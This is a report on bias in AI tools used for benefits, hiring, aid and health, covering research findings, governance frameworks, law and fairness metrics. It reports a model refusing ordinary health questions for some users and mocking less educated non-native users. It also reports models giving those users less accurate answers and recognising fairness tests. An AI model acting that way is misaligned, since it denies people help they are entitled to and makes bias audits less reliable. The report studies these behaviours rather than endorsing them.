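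Later training can also add a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models before and after this training and found that the finished versions were 3.6% less likely to hire older workers. The developer of one family of models, Olmo, had released versions from successive training stages, so the researchers could trace the change in those models to supervised fine-tuning. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants on their skills and experience, so a developer who tracked only the quality of the choices would have missed the bias.

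### Users with less schooling or less English

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether a model answers the same question equally well for everyone. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, level of English and country of origin. All the questions were multiple choice, so they could count right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

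GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. The drop was largest for users who were both. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, against 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and judged about 44% of them condescending or mocking. Some of these imitated broken English. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions on topics such as anatomy and female health. A charity that offers health advice to refugees would be serving the same kinds of users.

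Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human feedback contributes to bias. Raters who know little about a topic tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. Their experiment didn't test this explanation.

The numbers shouldn't be applied to today's models, which are several generations newer. The biographies were also exaggerated, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their village. But an assistant that remembers earlier conversations or can read a client's case file gets this kind of description with every question.

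The wording of a caseworker's prompt can have a similar effect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an emergency triage audit in which stigmatising language in a single sentence moved models towards less aggressive treatment. Rotterdam's fraud model used caseworkers' comments as inputs, and a language model can use such comments without a dedicated database column.

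*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found the opposite gap when it tested how well two models predicted harmful side effects of drugs for users with different backgrounds. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, was more accurate for people with little education or unstable housing than for postgraduates and the privately insured. ChatGPT-4o also did worse for highly educated users. An irrelevant description of the user affected accuracy in both studies, but a deployer can't assume that the least educated users always get the worst answers.

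### Languages with little data

More than 260 million people speak Bengali. English has a similar number of native speakers but thousands of times more language data and tools, according to *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025). A common remedy is to further train a multilingual model, or one built for the language, on a local dataset. Das and colleagues examined where bias comes from when people do this.

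Researchers trained two models, mBERT and BanglaBERT, on each of 19 Bengali datasets, which gave 38 tools for rating whether a text is positive or negative. BanglaBERT specialises in Bengali, while mBERT covers 104 languages. Both are much simpler than a chatbot, but researchers can rebuild them dozens of times, changing one factor at a time, which is hardly possible with a commercial chatbot.

Bangladeshis usually call water *pani*, while Bengalis in India usually call it *jol*. One tool gave the test sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" a strongly positive score of 0.98 out of 1 with *pani*, but 0.11 with *jol*. Of the 38 tools, 61% rated sentences about men more positively and 24% rated those about women more positively. Half favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% favoured Indian ones.

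The direction of the bias depended on the combination of dataset and model. Two datasets that made mBERT favour women made BanglaBERT favour men. Checking a dataset or a base model separately would therefore not show how the finished tool behaves. BanglaBERT, the specialised model, did somewhat better overall. By a count of the study's results for gender, religion and nationality, it showed little or no consistent bias in 15 of 57 cases, compared with 6 for mBERT.

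Das and colleagues found no significant link between a tool's bias and the gender, religion or nationality of the people who made its dataset. This is only weak evidence that developers' backgrounds don't matter. Developers of just 12 datasets answered the survey, and most were Muslim men from Bangladesh, so there was little variation to compare.

### Speech, translation and search

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) measured the gap in speech recognition mentioned earlier by testing five commercial systems, which had error rates of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. As a rough illustration, suppose the answer to a caller's question depends on two words, such as "eviction" and "Friday", and each is equally likely to go wrong. At these rates, a system gets both words right 66% of the time for white callers (0.81 × 0.81) and 42% of the time for Black callers (0.65 × 0.65). The language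 model then works from the garbled text, and even if it treats all text equally, it won't recover the missing words. Speech recognition has improved since 2020, so a deployer should measure the current gap with its own callers instead of relying on these rates.

Translation can add information the user never gave. Bengali pronouns don't show gender, so software that translates a Bengali message into English often has to choose "he" or "she". If it guesses wrong about a single mother, the model may give her advice meant for a father.

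Many assistants also search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the model, a method called retrieval. This usually helps, because it ties the answer to the organisation's own rules, but anything missing from the documents can also be missing from the answer. A claimant who writes "they stopped my money" may not find a page headed "Suspension of award", while a caseworker who knows the official term will. Search tools that match meaning as well as wording reduce this problem. But they can't find a page that the agency never wrote, so a refugee may get a fluent answer based on the rules for citizens. Retrieval is probably the easiest source of bias for a deployer to fix, because the documents are its own.

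### Judgements about poor people

Lukk's benchmark comes closest to the work of a hardship fund. It contains 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and Lukk had 14 models rate them, rank them or divide $10,000 among them. The requests differ in the applicant's name, which signals race and gender, and in the reason for the hardship. In different versions of one rent request, for example, the applicant lost a job after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding something better, or was fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Another version adds that the applicant has started treatment and has been sober for over 30 days.

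The models consistently favoured people whose hardship had an outside cause over people who seemed to have caused their own. This effect was several to roughly ten times as large as the differences by race or gender. The racial gap was $36 when the requests in a prompt differed only in the names, and $121 when Lukk disguised the comparison by also varying the applicants' stories.

Surveys show that people in Western countries judge welfare claimants in much the same way, so the models reproduce a common human attitude. Whether this counts as bias depends on the programme. A fund that weighs personal responsibility might accept it. But if a fund considers only need under its rules, the model is adding a condition that nobody adopted, and people with addictions will be harmed most. Young and Matthews cite an emergency triage audit that found a similar pattern. Homelessness, substance use and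 psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

Language models can also misclassify what people say about the poor. Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, used six models to label posts, news and council speeches about homelessness, and compared their labels with those of trained people. On average, the models overstated the share of texts opposing nearby shelters or housing by 11.5 percentage points and understated the share making a factual claim by 30.5 points. They tended to treat any mention of housing, or any question, as a sign of opposition. Five of the six labelled a post as opposition when it complained that everybody wants affordable housing but nobody will give up a two-car garage. A council that relied on such a tool could drop plans for a shelter because the tool overstated local opposition.

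### Are newer and more capable models fairer?

On race and gender, newer models look fairer, at least when a name is the only clue. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with 1.6 points in an earlier experiment on large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. The trend is less certain than the individual results because the study tested only one model from the oldest generation.

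Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference by race or gender. The models often recognised obvious tests. When applications differed only in a name or a hobby, the models ranked them all equal, and in a separate session they described 89% of these prompts as tests of fairness or bias. Disguised comparisons showed no reliable gap either, and the models described only 2% of those prompts that way. For rankings in lending and triage, though, the data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

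Young and Matthews studied pain treatment, where doctors have long undertreated Black patients. Across 17 models and 1,386 comparisons, they found no difference by race or sex that remained after they corrected for the number of tests. The few differences that remained within individual models favoured Black patients. The choice of model had a far larger effect. For the same white male patients, 6% of one model's responses recommended a high opioid dose, compared with 93% of another's.

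Some evidence about access to care is encouraging. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health with 60 medical scenarios and 960 interactions, including some where the patient lacked insurance or transport. According to the abstract quoted by Medical Brief, neither these barriers nor race or gender significantly affected the advice, but the study could not rule out differences large enough to matter clinically.

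Greater capability doesn't seem to be the main reason for the improvement. Omar and colleagues found bias regardless of a model's size. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, Claude Opus refused less educated foreign users much more often than the far smaller Llama 3 8B did. In Karr and colleagues' study, size helped with one error. GPT-4.1 overstated opposition to shelters by 4 points, while the small Qwen model, which an agency might run on its own computers to protect privacy, overstated it by 27. But GPT-4.1 overstated the share of harmful generalisations by almost 10 points, and the small Phi-4 Mini got it right.

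A more likely reason is that developers have worked on the biases people most often test for. Swapping a Black name for a white one is a standard check, and developers can train their models to pass it. Probably few developers check how a model responds to an applicant who lost a job through drinking, and Lukk found that models from seven providers responded to this in much the same way.

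## What must an organisation settle before it starts testing?

Whether a test's results are acceptable depends on what the organisation wants the tool to do and which mistakes it can tolerate. For example, the same ranking of applicants can break one hardship fund's rules and follow another's.

### Decisions to write down first

The organisation should state the tool's purpose in a plain sentence about people, such as "find children at risk of serious harm". *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework for humanitarian organisations, advises that a project isn't ready if nobody can state the problem without mentioning AI. Someone answerable for the service should choose the purpose. In the Latin American child-welfare system, the developers effectively chose it when they picked the outcome their model could predict best.

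The organisation has to list the people the tool could hurt, including some who never use it, such as relatives whose records are used to calculate a score and people missing from the registers. It also needs to measure how well the present process works, including its errors by group, because this is much harder after launch, when the old process has gone.

Deciding which errors are worst means putting a rough price on them. Suppose a correct flag does an amount of good *b* and a wrong flag does an amount of harm *h*. If *p* is the tool's precision, its flags do more good than harm on average when

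*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently *b*/*h* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

At Rotterdam's estimated precision of 32%, flagging is justified only if a correct flag does at least 2.1 times as much good as a wrong flag does harm. For the child-welfare model, the ratio is about 22, so an agency that investigates every flagged family is judging that finding one child justifies about 22 needless investigations. That judgement may be right, but a named person should make it openly. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the harm, so a tool can meet the threshold even if nearly all its wrong flags fall on one group.

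The organisation should then write down what result would stop the launch, for which groups and on which measure. After a year of work and a public announcement, almost any result can look good enough. A test with several measures and many groups will nearly always produce some figures that favour the tool, and a team that hasn't set a rule in advance can choose those to justify the launch.

Finally, somebody must have the power to refuse to launch a system. McElhinney and colleagues insist that the team building it should not also approve its launch, and suggest giving that power to an existing risk committee, ethics board or senior leadership group.

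### Can an audit approve an unfair policy?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective can certify an unequal policy. Their example is the US health tool that predicted costs instead of illness. They call the wider danger "bias laundering", which can happen without anyone intending it. A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a compliance check and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit.

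One proposal is to add a "power test" to existing audits, with questions about who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. The questions about benefits and errors would change what counts as performance. If an agency saves staff time by making claimants gather documents and wait for appeals, it has shifted part of the burden onto them, and an audit should count that burden.

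However, the health tool is also a good argument for measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem with its objective, which was to predict cost, by comparing its scores with blood tests and diagnoses. A committee that asked who had defined the problem might have accepted the answer that the industry usually chose cost. A discussion of power would also not have revealed how much more often Rotterdam's system flagged migrants because of its language records. Ragnedda and Ruiu themselves call audits necessary and group error rates important.

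Their argument is strongest against audits that compare a tool only with its own target. But even a test against an independent measure of need cannot show whether a government should investigate welfare recipients so intensively. An organisation therefore has to debate the policy separately before testing, because a good result can make it look settled.

### The SAFE AI framework

SAFE AI turns these decisions into a procedure for aid agencies. CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with trustworthy information in crises, produced it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, and the UK government funded it. Version 1.1, from May 2026, sets out the steps in detail. According to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page, version 1.2 replaced it in August 2026. The page's summary has the same four stages, decision gates and three risk tiers, but a deployer should take the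 checklists from the newer version.

The tier determines how much work a project needs. The times below are the framework's estimates.

| Tier | Typical use | Time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse, such as summaries of notes | 1 to 2 days | Short impact assessment and short written record |
| 2, enhanced | Shapes priorities or operations, with staff oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full impact assessment, technical checks and targeted community involvement |
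| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | As tier 2, plus full co-design with the community and continuing monitoring, probably with outside specialists |

If the tier is in doubt, the higher one applies. But the boundary between tiers 2 and 3 depends partly on whether people oversee the tool, and deployers may overestimate how well their staff do this. A city with a model like Rotterdam's could choose tier 2 on the grounds that caseworkers oversee it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and that explanations can make them more likely to accept it whether or not it is right. Unless the deployer has evidence that its staff catch errors, it is safer to choose the tier as if they don't.

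Each of the four stages ends in a decision gate, where the organisation decides whether to proceed. An impact assessment, a structured set of questions about possible harms and safeguards, supports the first two gates. The team answers one set before committing to AI and, for tiers 2 and 3, a longer set before building or deploying. In *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) list four red lines for the first assessment. A project stops if it could do any of the following and nobody can prevent it:

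- create or materially increase protection or safeguarding risks for affected people or staff
- spread dangerous misinformation or harmful guidance at scale, without reliable safeguards
- systematically exclude or disadvantage a group in ways that nobody can detect and correct
- make the organisation so reliant on suppliers that it loses its independence or becomes unacceptably exposed to a conflict.

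The red line on exclusion matters most for structural bias. It covers exclusion that nobody can detect, so an organisation that cannot compare groups cannot honestly say that its tool does not cross it. Being able to test for bias is therefore a condition of going ahead.

At the third gate, after testing, technical and programme leads record their approval and the performance levels they consider acceptable, and name the person who can pause, change or shut down the system. The fourth gate applies for as long as the tool runs. At this gate, the organisation can continue using the tool, adjust how staff use it, report a fault to the supplier, pause the tool or decommission it.

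An organisation can legitimately refuse to use an AI tool at any gate. It might refuse because affected people would have no real way to challenge an error, because nobody is clearly accountable, or because the main reason for adopting AI is urgency, cost or a donor's expectations. A team that refuses records its reasons, what it will do instead and what would have to change for it to reconsider. This record can protect staff if a new director or donor later revives the idea.

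The framework has some large gaps. It is not binding, and organisations approve their own systems, although its authors plan an independent audit body. It also does not prescribe test methods or set numerical limits on disparities, so one agency could pass the third gate after testing ten questions in English, and another after testing thousands in every language its clients speak.

### A chatbot in a refugee camp

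Suppose an aid agency in Kakuma, a refugee camp in northern Kenya, wants a chatbot to tell residents what aid their household qualifies for and how to appeal. The agency and its figures are invented, but the chatbot would explain a real policy, Kakuma's "differentiated assistance" model, which aims to direct aid to the most vulnerable households. The Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025) argues that the model undermines refugee protection unless it captures everyone's vulnerability fully and accurately.

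The chatbot belongs in tier 3, even though it decides nothing. A family that receives a wrong answer may never apply.

**Concept.** The agency states the problem without mentioning AI: residents wait two weeks to learn why their aid has changed. It asks residents what would help before it suggests a chatbot. They might prefer more help-desk staff or a weekly radio programme, either of which could be cheaper. They might also say that the categories themselves are wrong. A chatbot could then explain the categories perfectly in every language and pass any test of equal treatment without addressing residents' main complaint. The agency would have to decide whether faster explanations are still worthwhile.

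Another ground for refusal is a disproportionate effect on people who cannot opt out. A strict reading would rule out almost any tool connected with camp aid, because residents have no other provider. McElhinney and colleagues allow a project to continue if it can mitigate the problem. Here that would mean keeping a staffed help desk and making sure nobody loses aid or waits longer for refusing the chatbot.

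At the design stage, the agency and residents agree that the chatbot may never close a case or reject an appeal. They decide that the worst error is an answer that leads an eligible household to believe it doesn't qualify, and they limit such answers to 3% in each language separately. The table shows why this matters, using error rates from a later test and the number of questions the agency expects in a year.

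| Language | Questions from eligible households | Wrongly discouraging answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Somali | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| Dinka | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

This chatbot would pass a 3% limit on discouraging answers overall, even though Dinka speakers ask 10% of the questions and receive 40% of those answers.

During development, residents who speak each language test the chatbot, and the agency halts the launch because of wrong answers in Dinka. It could try another model or leave Dinka out. Leaving it out would avoid the wrong answers but keep Dinka speakers in the two-week queue while everyone else gets an instant reply. This might be acceptable if the agency commits the staff time it saves to a Dinka help line. Without such a plan, McElhinney and colleagues would have the agency stop the project, because the chatbot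 cannot serve all the languages the operation needs. Whatever the agency decides, someone outside the project team should approve the decision.

The same limits apply after launch, and any change to the underlying model requires a new assessment. A committee of residents can require the agency to pause the chatbot. The help desk must be able to take over at short notice because the chatbot could lose its funding or its vendor.

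### Participation without influence

The residents' committee is probably the hardest part of this plan to put into practice. In December 2024, CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya consulted refugees in Kakuma and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement about AI. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls this the first documented effort to involve refugee communities in the design and governance of AI, and concludes that power imbalances undermined genuine involvement.

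McElhinney and colleagues report that the risk of empty consultation came from inequality between people who give aid and people who receive it, and between technical experts and people with direct experience. Lack of knowledge was a lesser obstacle. Agencies had sometimes consulted residents before and then ignored their views, so residents had little reason to expect this time to be different. CDAC Network's *Why community engagement is the smart strategy for AI in humanitarian response* describes young people at a consultation in Kakuma as eager to discuss how technology affects their lives.

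This pilot gives good reason to distrust consultation without power, but it doesn't show that a community veto produces a fairer tool. It ran in one place, no working system was at stake, and the organisers already favoured participation. It also relied on relationships that FilmAid Kenya had built over years, which a newly arrived agency would not have.

The problem extends well beyond Kakuma. A 2026 study in Alternatives Humanitaires, based on twelve interviews and two workshops with participants from several regions, found that communities still rarely take part in decisions about deploying technology. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that workshops are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, the acceptable risk and the supplier.

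An agency can check whether participation gives residents any influence by asking which decisions they could change. McElhinney and colleagues require the agency to state which decisions it shares and which it keeps, to give residents information about the system's performance and limits, and to let them trigger a review that can pause or stop the system. The agency should also pay residents for their time. A tier 3 project should not go ahead if it can't give the community real influence over whether and how the system operates.

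Even a committee with a veto may represent the camp badly. Established leaders are easier to recruit than women without phones or speakers of a minority language, and taking part can expose people to surveillance or reprisals. The agency needs safe, private ways to hear from people who will not sit on a committee.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats a tool as high-risk when a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The provider, usually the vendor, must examine its data for possible bias, document the system and complete a conformity assessment. The deployer, the organisation using the tool, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the tool and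 keep its logs for at least six months. It must also inform people when it uses the tool to make, or help make, decisions about them. A chatbot that only explains the rules may not count as high-risk.

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk tools. The assessment covers how they will use the tool, for how long and how often, who it may affect, the specific risks to those people, human oversight, and what happens if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate", so an agency could complete the assessment without speaking to any claimants.

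Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which EU law normally protects strictly. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The 2024 text gives this permission to providers, not deployers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening it, so a deployer that wants to run its own test should check the current wording.

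The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote that month that a political agreement had postponed them while work on standards and guidance continued. The new date for benefit tools is reportedly 2 December 2027, which a deployer should confirm in the EU's Official Journal before planning around it. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply during the delay, and Dutch authorities have already used them to act against biased selection.

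In Britain, the public sector equality duty, set out in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The vendor had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court found this understandable but held that the police could not delegate their duty. It did not find that the software was biased. The ruling is directly relevant to any public body that buys a tool on a vendor's assurance, because the breach was the failure to investigate.

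The Equality Act also prohibits indirect discrimination that lacks sufficient justification. Sargeant and colleagues apply this to a common safeguard, in which a tool hides its uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to staff. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with sparse records, so the safeguard can leave those groups with slower and less consistent manual decisions. They argue that showing the prediction with a warning is legally safer, but say it is uncertain whether this leads to better decisions. Poverty is not a protected characteristic under either route. In Scotland and Wales, however, some public bodies must consider socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions.

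New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days beforehand. The audit compares selection rates, or scoring rates, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. It need not cover age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool with a large disparity can satisfy the audit requirement, although other discrimination laws still apply.

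The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, maintain human oversight and provide a route of appeal. High-impact AI can include tools that decide access to public benefits. The memorandum doesn't directly bind charities or private firms. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those run by charities. But an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional disparities, the kind that structural bias usually produces.

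State law varies and changes quickly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Colorado passed a broader act on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its start to June 2026. Deployers in Colorado should check which provisions now apply.

### Duties that miss small charities

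A small charity that distributes its own money can fall outside most of these rules. The AI Act's benefits category covers public authorities and those acting for them, so it probably doesn't cover a private hardship fund that ranks applicants. Such a fund would also usually not have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The public sector equality duty applies to a charity only when it carries out a public function, and Local Law 144 applies only when the charity acts as an employer or employment agency.

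Even small charities have some legal duties. In Britain, the general ban on discrimination in providing services applies to charities, with some exceptions for those set up to serve a particular group. European and UK data protection law applies to organisations of any size, and requires an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. That assessment examines how the organisation handles data but, as McElhinney and colleagues note, it doesn't settle whether a tool's outputs are accurate and unbiased.

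The law may offer even less protection in a refugee camp, because many humanitarian organisations work in places without AI-specific legislation and UN agencies have broad immunity from national courts. A donor can partly fill the gap by making a bias test and a complaints route conditions of a grant. Otherwise the charity has to set its own stopping rule and publish it, so that others can hold the charity to it.

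### What to demand from a vendor

A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It should ask the vendor for test results by group, including the number of people and the number of errors of each type in each group, along with the test date and the version tested. A claim of "95% accuracy across all demographics" is close to useless if the test included only twelve Dinka speakers. The vendor should also show that the test participants resemble the people the deployer serves and that the model was not trained on the participants' data. If the vendor has no such results, the deployer needs permission and access to run the tests itself.

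These results apply only to the version tested, so the contract should require notice of changes to the model, its data or its features, and an explanation of how they may affect accuracy and bias. For high-risk or public-facing tools, McElhinney and colleagues also want deployers to have the right to pause or defer an update until they have assessed it. In the camp example, the agency could then rerun its questions in all three languages before residents used the new version.

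The right to audit should cover documentation, the origin of the training data, logs and performance records, and should last for a set period after the contract ends. A short clause may be enough for tier 1. Higher tiers need terms on outside auditors, how often they may check, and who may see their findings. Without those terms, a deployer could have a right to audit but be unable to show an independent expert anything useful.

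To leave a vendor safely, the deployer needs its data in a usable format, the system's documentation and a timetable for deleting the data the vendor holds. It should also be able to suspend the tool without losing access to clients' records. Otherwise a stopping rule is of little use, because stopping the tool would also shut down the service. The framework's minimum terms also include liability for errors that harm affected people and penalties for serious breaches. It recommends treating a vendor's refusal of the minimum terms as a reason not to buy.

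A charity with five employees and a standard chatbot subscription cannot negotiate most of this. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that organisations jointly press large suppliers, and a group of charities could share the cost of testing. The charity could also run a model itself, which would let it keep one version until it is ready to change. It would then need the expertise to maintain and secure the model, and would have no vendor to hold responsible. If none of these is possible, the charity can still use the chatbot only for work that staff can easily check and reverse, and have people answer questions about who qualifies for help.

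## How is unequal treatment measured, and why do the measures conflict?

A stopping rule has to specify a measure of unequal treatment, and the choice of measure can decide the result. The same tool can treat two groups equally on one measure and very unequally on another, even when all the counts are correct.

A hypothetical benefits office runs a scoring model on 2,000 claims, half from people with steady pay and half from people whose pay changes every week. Claimants must report each change in income, so those with irregular pay make more mistakes. Their base rate, the share of claims with an error, is 20%, compared with 10% for people with steady pay. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the claims with errors, and half of its flags are correct.

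| | Irregular pay | Steady pay |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the claim, flagged (*c*) | 120 | 60 |
| Error in the claim, missed (*m*) | 80 | 40 |
| No error, wrongly flagged (*w*) | 120 | 60 |
| No error, left alone (*l*) | 680 | 840 |
| Total (*n*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### Six ways to compare the groups

Each measure below corresponds to a different question a claimant might ask. A tool treats the two groups equally on a measure if the answer is the same for both.

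| Measure | Formula | The claimant's question | Irregular pay | Steady pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (*c* + *w*)/*n* | How often does the tool flag people like me? | 24% | 12% |
| False positive rate | *w*/(*w* + *l*) | If my claim is correct, how likely is a flag anyway? | 15% | 6.7% |
| False negative rate | *m*/(*m* + *c*) | If my case is one the tool should find, how likely is it to miss me? | 40% | 40% |
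| Precision | *c*/(*c* + *w*) | If the tool flagged me, how likely is it to be right? | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongly flagged share | *w*/*n* | What share of my whole group does it flag in error? | 12% | 6% |
| Calibration | share of true cases among people with score *s* | Does my score mean the same as it would in the other group? | needs the scores | needs the scores |

A vendor could truthfully report that precision and detection are equal, and a claimants' group could still be right that the tool flags honest people with irregular pay 2.25 times as often as honest people with steady pay.

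The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* wrongly defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong flags among all flags, which is 1 minus precision. By that definition, the rate would be 50% for both groups here, which would hide the gap between them.

The measures also need different data. An office can compare flag rates without knowing any outcomes. It needs the outcomes of flagged cases only to calculate precision and the wrongly flagged share. The two error rates also require outcomes for people who weren't flagged, which usually means random checks. The wrongly flagged share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, is therefore a practical substitute for the false positive rate, and the two are close when base rates are low.

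A tool is calibrated within groups if its scores match the actual rate of errors in each group. If it gives 100 people in each group a score of 0.3, about 30 in each should turn out to have an error. Sargeant and colleagues note that developers rarely check calibration even for the whole population, let alone within groups. It matters most when caseworkers see the scores, because they have a reason to treat the groups differently if a score of 0.3 means a 20% chance of an error in one group and 40% in another.

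But a calibrated score can still be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults.

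### Where the conflict comes from

The counts in the first table depend on each other. In a group with base rate *p*, the tool correctly flags *c* = *n* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision then determines how many wrong flags come with them: *w* = *c* × (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing *w* by the *n* × (1 − *p*) people with no error gives the false positive rate, FPR:

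FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 15% for people with irregular pay and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7% for people with steady pay. If precision and detection rates are the same for both groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. Recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants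 and 39% among white defendants, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

Her result holds for any tool at any threshold, except a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because the middle factor of the identity is then zero. If base rates differ between groups and precision is equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal between groups.

The benefits office could accept the gap in false positive rates. It could instead keep precision at 50% and lower the false positive rate for irregular pay to 6.7%, but detection in that group would fall from 60% to about 27%, and the tool would miss 147 claims with errors instead of 80. Or it could let precision differ between the groups. Matching the false positive rates at 6.7% while keeping detection at 60% would require a better model, with 69% precision for irregular pay. Matching them at 15% would be easy,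 but the office would flag another 75 honest people with steady pay without helping anyone with irregular pay.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People for whom the outcome is true have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.
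- People for whom it is not true have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.

In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of true cases. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or equivalently *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

The two groups of claimants would therefore need both *x* = 0.25(1 − *y*) and *x* = 0.111(1 − *y*). Both equations hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The conflict also disappears if the groups have equal base rates, because the two equations are then the same. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however someone arrives at the scores, so caseworkers who estimate risk by hand face the same conflict.

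Even a perfect tool would fail a test for equal flag rates, because it would flag 200 people with irregular pay and 100 with steady pay. Picking 18% of claims at random would, on average, give both groups the same flag rate and the same two error rates. Only precision would differ, at 20% for irregular pay and 10% for steady pay. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie work out which common measures a yes-or-no tool can satisfy together.

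### How large the conflict is

These theorems are about exact equality, which few offices need. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how far a tool has to fall short. They consider yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that

total unfairness = mean squared error × (group's share of true cases − group's share of other cases)

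The left side is a weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in average scores. In the benefits example, people with irregular pay account for 67% of the claims with errors and 47% of the correct ones, so the last factor is 0.2. The office can't change that factor by adjusting the model, but a more accurate model reduces the total. A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged only shifts unfairness between measures, and one that reduces accuracy raises the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, repair methods that improved one measure tended to worsen another and raise the total.

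The total is a net figure, so a gap against a group can cancel a gap in its favour. A small total therefore doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

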